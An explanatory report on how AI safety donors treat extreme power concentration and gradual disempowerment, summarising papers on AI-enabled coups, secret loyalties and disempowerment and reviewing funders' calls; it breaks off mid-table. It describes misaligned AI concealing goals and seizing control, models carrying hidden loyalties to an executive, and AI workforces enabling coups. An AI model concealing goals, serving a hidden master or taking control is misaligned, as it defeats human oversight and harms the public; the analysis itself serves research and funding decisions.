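# Power concentration and gradual disempowerment in AI safety donors' priorities and grants

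## The risks and the donors

Philanthropic funding for AI safety took shape in the mid-2010s, when a few wealthy donors began paying researchers to study how advanced artificial intelligence might go badly wrong. Most of the money went to work on the risk that people would build AI systems with goals nobody intended and then lose control of them. From about 2023, some of the same donors began to name two more risks. The first, power concentration, is that a small group of people might use AI to take power over everybody else and keep it. The second, gradual disempowerment, is that people in general might lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work in the economy, the state and culture, without anybody seizing power.

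80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, now lists "power-seeking AI systems" and "extreme power concentration" among its core problems, and "gradual disempowerment" among its emerging priorities. To check whether donors have given much money to work on these risks, we first have to distinguish them, and they overlap more than their separate entries suggest.

### What the terms mean

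Misalignment, the older worry, occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Mild forms are a nuisance. Most of the early funding addressed the extreme form, in which a very capable system acquires power to serve those goals and people cannot take that power back.

Extreme power concentration, as used here, means that a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting, largely unchecked control over everyone else. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a funding call that closed in July 2026, similarly refers to "durable control over the lives of everyone else". *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a definition of power borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power if it can get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem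 profile published by 80,000 Hours, reserves the term "extreme" for a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, a level of control that no government or company comes close to today.

An AI-enabled coup is one way power could become extremely concentrated. In such a coup, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately, without the human cooperation that coups used to need. A coup may still fall short of extreme concentration because, as Hadshar points out, somebody who captures one institution, even the most powerful government in the world, could still be far from making every decision that matters.

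In autocratic capture, people already in office use AI for surveillance, repression or administration, and so free themselves from elections, courts and other checks. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a 2025 interview published by Robert Wiblin, Davidson, a researcher on AI and power, calls this "autocratisation". Davidson distinguishes it from military coups and from private groups that build their own armed forces.

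Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts it with the sudden takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. People keep economies and governments roughly on their side partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because those systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Each time an institution replaces people with AI, people lose some of that influence. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how this might happen at a company. A firm adopts AI because it works, and its competitors have to follow. Some years later, the directors try to overrule their AI's strategy and the share price collapses, because the AI's plan was better.

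Any of these routes could lead to lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of the research group Formation Research, puts the time span at centuries or longer. *What is lock-in* surveys older definitions, including one in which some property of the world will very likely hold for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a single AI-based decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values never change. Longview argues that authoritarian regimes now end when leaders die, foreigners intervene or citizens rebel, and that an AI-run regime might survive all three.

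| Risk | Who ends up with power | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | In the worst case, the AI system | No |
| Extreme power concentration | A small group of people | Usually, though wealth can collect in a few hands without a plan |
| AI-enabled coup | Whoever seizes power | Yes |
| Autocratic capture | People already in office | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular; institutions that AI systems run | No |
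| Lock-in | Whoever, or whatever, held it when change stopped | Not necessarily |

### Four cases

A president who wants to ignore an election result has to worry that human soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. He may not have that worry if his army consists largely of autonomous weapons. Hadshar describes how, if the military trains its systems to be loyal to the head of state instead of to the law, the official who commands them can use them for anything, including a coup. The AI would be working exactly as its designers specified. Because the president already holds office, the case begins as autocratic capture, and it becomes a coup when he uses the weapons to stay past his term.

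A company executive's AI models could secretly serve him. Researchers call this a secret loyalty, meaning that an AI system has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its users, its developers or the law. Longview describes such a model working across governments and markets, tilting millions of small decisions towards whoever it serves. In a fictional history by Hadshar, a company called Apex AI supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a US government council that controls AI development, and holds three of the council's nine seats. By 2035 its executives could take over the council outright, but they don't, because thousands of slightly slanted risk assessments already get them what they want. Elections could continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes voters choosing whichever candidate offers the best material benefits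 while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment out of sight.

The public could also lose power without any plot, if the government no longer needed its taxes or labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or mineral income and so has less need to bargain with its taxpayers. Governments now have selfish reasons to keep people healthy and educated, because such people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, and machines did the policing and the fighting, those reasons would weaken. The public would then lose most of its bargaining power, even if every official meant well and every AI system followed its instructions.

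Donors built the field around the last case, in which an AI system acquires goals its makers did not intend, conceals them, and takes control from everyone, including its owner.

### Where the cases overlap

Work on misalignment does not take care of the other risks, and it can make the first case more likely. The president's coup depends on weapons that obey him perfectly, so better techniques for making AI do what its owner wants also give coup plotters better tools. Hadshar notes that, conversely, fear that an AI might turn on its master gives a would-be dictator a reason to hold back. A donor who pays only for reliable obedience could therefore reduce the chance of an AI takeover and raise the chance of a human one.

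The two can also occur together. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes things very easy for misaligned systems, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and has few people left to monitor it. This is one commenter's reasoning, without data, but it seems right that removing humans from the chain of command also removes the people who would notice that an AI was misaligned.

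Secret loyalty falls between power concentration and misalignment. The model obeys the executive, but it has a goal that its users and most of the staff who built it never intended, which is the definition of misalignment. Some of the same tools therefore work against both risks. For example, Hadshar says that alignment audits, in which investigators examine a model for hidden objectives, would make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's goals.

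Different writers file the tax case under different risks. Kulveit and colleagues treat a state that has stopped needing its people as part of gradual disempowerment. Hadshar puts nearly the same mechanism under extreme power concentration, because she expects the AI companies to gain the influence that citizens lose. Longview invites work on it, as an "intelligence resource curse", in its call on power concentration. The disagreement is over whether a few people or none end up with power, which may be impossible to tell early on. In 80,000 Hours' account of gradual disempowerment, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI gain a good deal of power before they too start to lose it. A grant for research on the mechanism could reasonably count towards both risks.

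### Who the donors are

Six funders appear again and again in this field, and they differ enormously in size.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which also include malaria, farm animals and housing policy. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna; other donors supplied over $200 million. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety research in 2025, worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million in 2024. Its total AI giving was higher, because it also pays for policy work and for training people to enter the field.

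The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller than Coefficient Giving. It organises rounds in which panels of evaluators recommend grants, and most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, of which between $28 million and $31 million went to AI, depending on how one counts groups that also do other things. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants alone came to about five times as much.

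The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, makes grants and campaigns on AI policy. Its money comes mainly from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it tokens then worth more than $600 million. The institute also spends on its own staff and campaigns, so the size of that gift is a poor guide to its yearly grantmaking.

Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors on where to give and runs funds that pool their contributions. In its 2026 call, it expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year.

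The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individual researchers, and pays out roughly a few million dollars a year. Its money comes from many private donors, and Open Philanthropy has also contributed. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that grew out of enthusiasm for nanotechnology in the 1980s, uses its donors' money to make AI grants on a similar scale.

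The six are less independent than they look in a list, because Tallinn's money and Moskovitz's each reach several of them. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which has done much to popularise the terms above. If one of the big donors changes its mind, the change can show up in several places and be mistaken for a broader trend.

### From a sentence to a grant

A donor can show that it cares about a risk in several ways, some of them much cheaper than others.

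Naming a risk in a strategy document costs a donor nothing, because the donor can add it to the list without taking money from the risks already there. Such statements also tend to be broad. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in the 2025 letter that it was taking a diversified approach to AI and had no single theory of how to make things go well. That would be consistent with its approach whether it spent $50 million on power concentration or nothing.

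A dedicated call is better evidence. In a call, usually titled a request for proposals or RFP, a funder says what work it wants to pay for and invites applications. The funder has to write the call, publish criteria that outsiders can cite, and read the applications. A call also shows what the funder would turn away. Longview, for example, told applicants to focus on extreme power concentration and not on neighbouring subjects such as AI safety in general. Calls can also lead to large increases in funding. Coefficient Giving credits a detailed call in early 2025 with helping to more than triple its technical safety grants within the year, though it sped up its approval process at the same time. But a funder that dislikes the applications can close a call without funding any of them.

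An earmarked budget makes that harder. A donor that publicly sets aside a sum for one risk shows how much it is giving up elsewhere, and it can't quietly spend the money on something else. Readers can also compare the sum with the rest of the donor's giving. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants that year totalled about forty times as much. The comparison is rough because it sets one programme against a full year of grants from a much bigger funder, but the gap is wide even allowing for that.

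A grant is the strongest evidence of the four, because by then the donor has chosen a recipient and paid out the money. It also has a definite amount, whereas an earmark may only set a maximum. A donor can make grants without taking any of the earlier steps, and can fund this work for years without announcing it as a priority.

Grants are imperfect evidence of a donor's priorities. A $50,000 grant shows that a donor acted on a risk, but it is weak evidence that the donor ranks the risk high, so the size of the grant matters too. Size can also mislead, because a small grant can support work that later becomes important. Coefficient Giving's first grant to what became MATS, now one of the main training programmes in AI safety, was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was some students' side project. Public records are also incomplete, and Hadshar mentions that more money for power concentration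 was available privately.

Identifying a grant's purpose also takes some judgement. A direct grant has the stated purpose of understanding or reducing extreme power concentration or gradual disempowerment. For example, it might fund a study of how executives could plant secret loyalties in their AI models. An adjacent grant has another main purpose, but its results could also reduce these risks. Funding for general methods of finding hidden goals in AI systems is adjacent, even if those methods later expose loyalties that an executive planted.

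## The research that put these risks before donors

In the first four months of 2025, three groups of researchers set out in detail how people might lose power to AI, or to other people who control it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January. In April Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. The worries behind all three were older, and some donors had probably known about them for years.

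### Forerunners

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, asked whether a totalitarian government could last. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and that the Soviet Union and China eased their repression after Stalin and Mao died, and he asked whether this was luck. He argued that a regime lasts only if its leaders hand over to successors who still believe in it, and that future leaders tend to lose their faith when they see how people live in freer countries. A regime that shut out those influences would fall behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the technologies to fear were those that made succession easier, and that the political trend to fear was a move towards world government. He named no particular technology in the extracts, but an AI system that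 went on enforcing a dead ruler's orders would fit his description.

After reading the finished book, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only danger in it that gave him pause. But he added a calculation that shows why someone might fund the research anyway. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is then worth $70,000. Many AI safety donors reason this way, so they can fund work on a risk they think is unlikely.

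Ten years later, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied similar worries to AI. Alongside great-power war and misalignment, Dafoe warned of "robust totalitarianism", in which lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons shift power from the public to its leaders. He noted that soldiers and officers have historically been able to refuse to carry out repression, but a dictator with autonomous weapons would not need their consent. He also worried that competition might erode people's values, as countries and companies repeatedly chose between what they cared about and keeping up with rivals.

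Dafoe addressed the agenda partly to philanthropists. He thanked Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, among others, so the people behind two of today's largest AI safety funders had probably met both ideas by 2018. They lacked an account detailed enough for critics to attack particular steps, and a list of projects to fund, until the papers of 2025 supplied both.

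### Why a coup needs people

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to arrest ministers, guard television stations and collect taxes, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Even then, thousands of people have to choose to stand aside, and civil servants have to keep working. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where most of those people would consider one illegitimate.

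AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper, starts with how coups work without AI. The paper's argument builds on that.

1. Seizing a state and then running it takes a great deal of labour, which until now only people could supply.
2. Those people limit what a leader can do, because enough refusals will stop a coup.
3. Advanced AI could do the same labour, in offices as well as on the streets.
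4. If the AI obeys one leader, and nobody has designed it to refuse illegitimate orders, that limit disappears.

The first two steps describe history. The third is a forecast that depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people, because a leader who still needs five thousand human technicians has to keep them on his side. The fourth depends on choices that developers and governments have not yet made.

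Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make such a coup more likely. One is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI that answers to him personally, as the president did with his army in the first of the four cases above. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A leader has to persuade that many people that their work is at least acceptable, but may not have to persuade AI systems.

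Secret loyalties would give the same opportunity to whoever builds the AI. A parliament can object if the army plans to deploy systems that openly take orders from the president alone, but it can't object to a loyalty that nobody has found. Hadshar adds that AI systems might pass such loyalties on to the later systems they help build, so a loyalty planted in a research model could eventually turn up in a military one.

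The paper also warns about exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government have AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. Companies already use some models they have not released. If AI comes to do most AI research, the leading developer's advantage could grow quickly, because its better models would build the next ones faster. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to detect, since outside auditors would examine the strongest models with weaker tools.

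Based on this diagnosis, the paper recommends that AI developers write rules against helping anyone seize power and enforce them against their own executives. It also recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced capabilities with several outside parties. For governments, it recommends setting principles for how officials may use advanced AI, overseeing the leading AI projects more closely, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

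To illustrate the last proposal with invented numbers, suppose each company's systems have an independent 10% chance of hiding a loyalty to its chief executive. If a government buys from three companies instead of one, the chance that all its systems are compromised falls from 10% to 0.1%, and even then they would be loyal to three different people. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10% to 27%. This seems a good trade if the sound systems can contain the compromised one. These figures don't hold if all three companies build on the same underlying model, because the risks are then no longer independent.

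Most of these safeguards share a weakness, because the people they would restrain are the ones who have to adopt them. Hadshar concedes that somebody in authority might remove protections once they became inconvenient. But she argues that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme power concentration, including most powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to a rival. That suggests acting early, while no executive or official can be confident of coming out on top.

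### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues are interested in a check on power that works without anybody refusing an order. Their case has six parts.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices and partly because these systems depend on them.
3. AI weakens both kinds of influence.
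4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one will find it harder to correct the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they may be unable to recover it, or in the end even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to test. Institutions have always needed people, so nobody has seen what a modern economy does when it no longer needs them.

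People have economic influence as workers and as customers, and most depend on their wages to be customers. An employer who treats staff badly may lose them, and companies make food and houses because people with wages buy them. If AI takes over the work, wages fall and companies gain more by selling to each other or to AI-run businesses.

People might not notice for some time, because they could be getting richer. Suppose wages make up $60 billion of a $100 billion economy. If AI makes the economy ten times larger and the share paid in wages drops from 60% to 12%, people receive $120 billion, twice as much as before, but they direct a much smaller share of economic activity. They begin to suffer only if spending from the other 88% pushes up the price of things they need, such as land and energy, faster than their incomes grow.

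The argument about culture resembles one about parasites. Songs, religions and political ideas have so far needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so an idea that ruins everyone who holds it tends to stop spreading. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work could keep an idea circulating whether or not it benefited people. They could also produce new ideas faster than people could find out which were harmful.

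In addition to their point about taxes, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments rely on the judgment of officials who are also citizens. A tax inspector or judge applies a bad law with some reluctance and hears from neighbours about its effects. If AI systems draft the laws, apply them and hear the appeals, people may keep the right to vote but no longer be able to follow how their government works.

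Today people use each of these institutions to correct the others. Voters make governments regulate companies, and journalists expose officials. If people lost influence over several institutions at once, they would no longer be able to do this. Highly automated companies might earn most of a country's income and use some of it to lobby for looser rules, which would earn them more. They could spend part of the extra income on the media and AI assistants that voters use to learn about politics. Every step would be legal, and no one would need to plan the sequence.

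*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of this story as a flowchart. Companies widely adopt capable AI, people lose their jobs, and they can then no longer afford the basics of survival. Because no single system or event causes the harm, the paper places most of the remedies late in the chain, in how society adapts to AI and whether it meets people's needs. The last step assumes that nobody provides the unemployed with another income, which is a political question.

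### A state that no longer lives on wages

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on that political question. Some oil states neglect their citizens, which is part of what economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect this neglect to spread to any state or company that can get its work done with AI instead of people. In a post introducing the work, they write that AI will remove the need for regular people in the economy. Dafoe (2022) had made the related point that a fall in labour's share of income could erode the relative equality on which democracy rests.

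The example below uses invented numbers to show how a government's incentives would change. In it, a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, both before and after AI takes over most of the work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Profits | $300 billion | $1,400 billion |
| Tax from wages | $150 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from profits | $60 billion | $280 billion |
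| Total revenue | $210 billion | $310 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 71% | 10% |

A finance ministry with $5 billion a year to spend could improve schools, which would raise wages by 5%, or build power stations, which would raise profits by 5%. Before AI, the schools would bring in $7.5 billion of extra tax and the power stations $3 billion, so a minister who cares only about money would choose schools. After AI, the schools would bring in $1.5 billion and the power stations $14 billion, so the same minister would let the schools decay even though the government is richer than before.

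The country could easily afford to look after everyone. A profits tax of about 33% would replace the $280 billion of take-home pay that workers have lost and keep the government's other spending at its old level. After paying it, owners would still have nearly four times their former profits. The "curse" therefore depends on motives, and it takes hold only if voters cannot make the government collect that tax.

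Drago and Laine doubt that voters could rely on this for long. When they appeared on the Limitless Podcast, the hosts summarised their thesis as the idea that AI that replaces labour could dismantle the incentives that gave rise to liberal democracy. Oil states give the thesis some support, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Pensioners are also hard for the thesis to explain. They pay little tax on wages and have little power to strike, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. A defender of the thesis could answer that workers still pay for those pensions, and that Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country. Neither example shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody's labour or taxes.

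The essays also describe how this might begin inside companies. In what Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement, firms automate entry-level jobs first and then work their way up. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) covers economic warning signs of this and things that might slow it, such as skills that workers have never written down.

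One remedy on the essays' website, *The Intelligence Curse*, is to democratise institutions and bring them closer to regular people as AI grows more powerful. The pair also want ordinary people to have AI tools, whereas a more centralised approach to safety would restrict them to a few trusted organisations. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which presents its privacy-preserving approach to AI as part of the answer, so he has a commercial interest in this remedy.

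### Could good advice prevent disempowerment?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user wanted. In the online discussion of the paper, critics replied that this underrates how useful such systems would be. They argued that anyone worried about losing influence could ask a wise and honest AI what was happening and what to do about it. People would still formally control most organisations, so they could vote to change course. If a few organisations went astray, everyone else could sue them.

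This objection is serious, because gradual disempowerment seems to require that billions of people overlook or tolerate a process that their own AI systems could explain to them. But advice that is good for each person can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to let AI set their strategy. If both keep people in charge, each earns $3 billion. If only one hands over to AI, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $1 billion. If both hand over, each earns $2 billion. An honest adviser must tell each board to hand over, because that earns more whatever the rival does. If both boards follow this advice, they lose control of their companies, and each company earns $1 billion less than if both had kept people in charge.

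The same advisers would tell both boards that a binding agreement to keep people in charge was worth $1 billion to each. Two companies might manage to reach one, but thousands of companies and dozens of rival governments would find it much harder. AI could help them negotiate and check on one another. One critic who made the case for good advice conceded that coordination problems might be an exception. Such problems look like the main case, and Dafoe's 2018 warning about competition described this same problem.

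Advice also has to lead to action. An AI system might tell a citizen that her country needs to rebuild its government completely, then refuse to help because its developer trained it never to help destabilise a state. She might not ask in the first place. In one scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, people accept the rule of a few oligarchs because they themselves are getting rich.

Dafoe thought that personal AI advisers could strengthen citizens against the state, for example by letting a voter promise to back a third party if 40% of the electorate did the same. But he expected advisers of that quality to arrive relatively late, close to human-level AI. Surveillance does not need such advanced AI. If governments get tools of control years before citizens get good advisers, citizens may already have lost the means to act on the advice.

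Opinions differ widely on how likely this is. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay responding to the paper, treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome unless something more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users. It expects people to hand over increasing power voluntarily and doubts that they would survive for long afterwards. The essay gives good reasons to think that aligned AI would not guarantee safety. But treating disempowerment as the baseline also assumes that people will fail to coordinate even with very good help, and there is little evidence either way.

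### Would AI take over before a dictator could?

*AI-Enabled Coups* faces a different objection, which is that an AI workforce able to seize a country for a general could presumably seize it for itself. If developers have not solved misalignment by the time such systems exist, the general may be a smaller danger than the AI. The owner becomes the danger if developers have solved it, because the AI then does what its owner wants.

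A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post about the paper, argued that if somebody told AI systems to take over a country and they handed power back to that person, it would be rather good evidence that alignment was working. Successful human coups therefore belong mostly to futures in which alignment has gone well, so a donor's estimate of the risk of AI taking control limits their estimate of the risk of a human coup. Suppose a donor gives a 60% chance to AI taking control itself as soon as it is able to run a coup, and expects a human plotter to succeed in one in five of the remaining futures. The chance of a human coup is then 8%. A donor who puts the chance of AI taking control at 10% and assumes the same success rate should put the chance of a human coup at 18%. Two donors can therefore agree on how likely human plotters are to succeed if AI doesn't take control, and still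 rank the two risks in opposite orders.

The objection is weaker against coups that need only modest AI. Autonomous weapons that reliably follow a president's orders don't have to be brilliant strategists or able to scheme against him. Dafoe similarly wrote in 2018 that political dynamics could cause catastrophe without human-level AI, for example by promoting totalitarianism. Secret loyalties probably require more capable systems, since the model has to behave normally until it can help whoever it secretly serves. The objection is strongest where a small group relies on exclusive access to AI that can outwit everyone else, because people can hardly supervise a system that much smarter than they are.

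The paper's case looks strongest when applied to heads of state who already command armies, and weaker when applied to an executive who uses a superhuman model to take over the world. Two of its proposals, a rule that military AI must obey the law and audits that look for hidden loyalties, would be worth having even if misalignment turned out to be the greater danger.

### Where the arguments need evidence

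Donors cannot learn from any of these works how probable its scenario is. The works show that certain outcomes would follow if AI replaced people almost completely, and if courts, elections and professional ethics stopped working without the support of human labour. Forecasts of the first condition vary widely. In a survey of leading AI researchers that Hadshar cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but put the 50% date for automating all occupations at 2116. The problem would be much milder if society had ninety years to adapt rather than ten.

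A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' LessWrong post wanted the paper to include more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, like its passage on rentier states. The commenter also suspected that the assumptions behind a good outcome matter in a much wider range of scenarios than the paper describes, in which case researchers might do better to work on those assumptions directly than to attempt something "systemic".

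The criticism continued in 2026 with *Why do we need social singularity?*, which examines the mechanisms proposed by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh had described how smaller AI-related harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. The paper points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But people who are losing their jobs still have votes for some years, and can still strike or riot. If they use those means to slow AI down, the process stops halfway, so a full account would have to explain why those efforts fail.

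Researchers could investigate some of the steps now. Historians can count how often coups failed because soldiers refused orders, and economists can compare what governments spend on schools before and after an oil discovery. Computer scientists can plant a harmless secret loyalty in a model and test whether auditors detect it. Gradual disempowerment is harder to study because it concerns whole societies, and the clearest evidence would arrive only once the process was well under way. Kulveit and colleagues propose to begin by measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours thinks the risk could be very important but says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

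## What donors' general AI documents say

Donors describe their AI work as a whole in strategy letters, scope statements and open calls for proposals. Neither extreme power concentration nor gradual disempowerment has its own heading in Open Philanthropy's broad calls for AI work, its chief executive's latest letter, or the Long-Term Future Fund's description of what it funds. The passages closest to either topic are part of a footnote from 2024 and a phrase in brackets from 2026.

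### Before 2024

Around 2024 Open Philanthropy compiled a guide to what its staff had written about AI since it first looked into the subject in 2015. Most of the pieces are about when very capable AI will arrive, or whether it will take power for itself. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance that by 2036 there would be "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that if companies raced to build very capable AI in the most straightforward way, misaligned AI would more likely than not take over. Joe Carlsmith asked in 2023 whether highly intelligent systems might seek power over people. Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote reports on economic growth and on how quickly AI might go from automating 20% of intellectual work to automating all of it.

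The guide comes closest to discussing power concentration under "further reading", near the end. The entries there include a series of essays by Carlsmith, partly about the ethics of seeking and sharing power, and a blog post by Cotra. Cotra argues that AI could respect its designers' intentions perfectly and still not be good for the world, which is also the starting point for the fear of AI-enabled coups.

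Open Philanthropy's leaders had thought about human misuse much earlier, near the start of its AI work. In a 2016 post on the case for funding AI safety, Karnofsky listed misuse alongside accidents as a risk and wrote that AI in the wrong hands could become a powerful tool for authoritarians. Two years later, Dafoe thanked him in the research agenda that warned of "robust totalitarianism". But Open Philanthropy's staff went on to write much more about AI systems seeking power than about people using AI to seek it.

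In December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers described its purpose as reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, an undated page on a grantmaking platform, has a longer version that opens in the same words. It warns of misalignment, describing AI systems many times smarter than people that "do not share our goals". The fund also welcomed applications on nuclear conflict and "long-term institutional reform". Someone who wanted to protect elections from a government using AI could have applied under institutional reform, but would have had to make that connection themselves.

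### The governance call and its footnote

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, which opened in 2024, invited anyone to apply for money to work on the rules and institutions around AI. Open Philanthropy also offered to share strong applications with more than 20 other philanthropists, who it thought would probably give over $50 million together that year. Its choice of subjects could therefore influence their grants as well as its own.

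The call opens with two examples of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Malicious people might deliberately misuse it, or humanity might lose control of powerful systems designed to act on their own. An AI-enabled coup would be a case of deliberate misuse, but the call does not mention coups. A footnote to this passage lists three extreme risks, with a note that there could be others:

- Misaligned AI systems permanently disempower humanity or drive it extinct.
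- AI systems help people develop extremely powerful biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or develop such weapons on their own.
- AI dramatically speeds up technological progress, which disrupts global institutions, the "geopolitical balance of power" or other parts of society, with effects that could be destabilising, unpredictable and perhaps irreversible.

The call uses "disempowerment" to mean a takeover by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for something that could happen even if AI systems did what their users wanted. The call's example of human misuse involves weapons, not seizing a government.

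The passage on disruption comes closest to describing both newer risks. It would cover a country that used a lead in AI to dominate its rivals, and it could cover the slow weakening of institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It fits a lasting dictatorship less well because, although the effects would be irreversible, the danger of such a regime is that it is too stable. On a generous reading, the call implies both risks in one item of a footnote.

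The call has six subject areas:

- technical tools for governance, such as model evaluations and controls on computing power
- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international agreements
- law
- strategic analysis, including research on how AI could lead to catastrophe

The list sorts proposals by type of work rather than by risk, so neither power concentration nor misalignment is one of the six areas. An applicant who wanted outside auditors to look for secret loyalties could have applied under company policy. A study of how a general might use an AI workforce to take over a country would have counted as strategic analysis. The legal area included antitrust, which can limit how much power a company acquires. But companies also worry that antitrust law could stop them from cooperating on safety, and Open Philanthropy did not specify which of these issues it had in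 mind.

Research on gradual disempowerment was harder to qualify for funding because Open Philanthropy ruled out governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks. An economist who wanted to study whether governments neglect schools once they no longer depend on wage taxes would have had to argue that the neglect could lead to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also gave applicants a reading list and told them that knowing its general perspective would probably improve their chances. The ten works named on the list are mainly about AI takeover, the speed of AI progress, and safety practices at AI companies, and none is about coups or authoritarian rule.

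By October 2024, Open Philanthropy had received more strong applications than its staff could keep up with, and it raised its bar for all applications. It had already told applicants that it expected to be less excited about subjects outside the six areas.

The call closed on 25 January 2026 under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving. The *Request for Proposals* still listed the same six areas in the same words, although the main papers on both risks had come out in the meantime. The funder had edited other parts of the page, for example to welcome proposals from across the political spectrum. But funders often leave an old call unchanged while they change what they fund, so the unchanged list is only mild evidence that staff had not changed their minds.

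Coefficient Giving said it wanted its staff to spend less time on the general governance call and more time looking for critical gaps themselves. It expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026 and had not decided when to open new governance calls. Power concentration may be one of the gaps staff identified, but Coefficient Giving did not list them in the announcement. Without a general governance call, outsiders also have one fewer document to check.

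### Twenty-one areas of technical research

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research closed to most applicants in April 2025. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The call is far more specific than the governance call. It lists 21 research areas, including eight that staff marked as favourites and three for which they set a high bar.

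Open Philanthropy also described the two dangers it had in mind, both forms of misalignment. The near-term danger is that AI systems about as capable as people might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. The longer-term one is that methods for controlling such systems might fail once AI becomes much more capable than people. Applicants might have to explain how their project related to these dangers, so the choice of dangers could affect who got funded.

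A few of the areas could still help against power concentration, as the right-hand column below suggests.

| Group of research areas | Number | Possible use against power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending AI systems in tests | 5 | Finding behaviour that somebody planted in a model |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Testing whether a model can hide what it is able to do |
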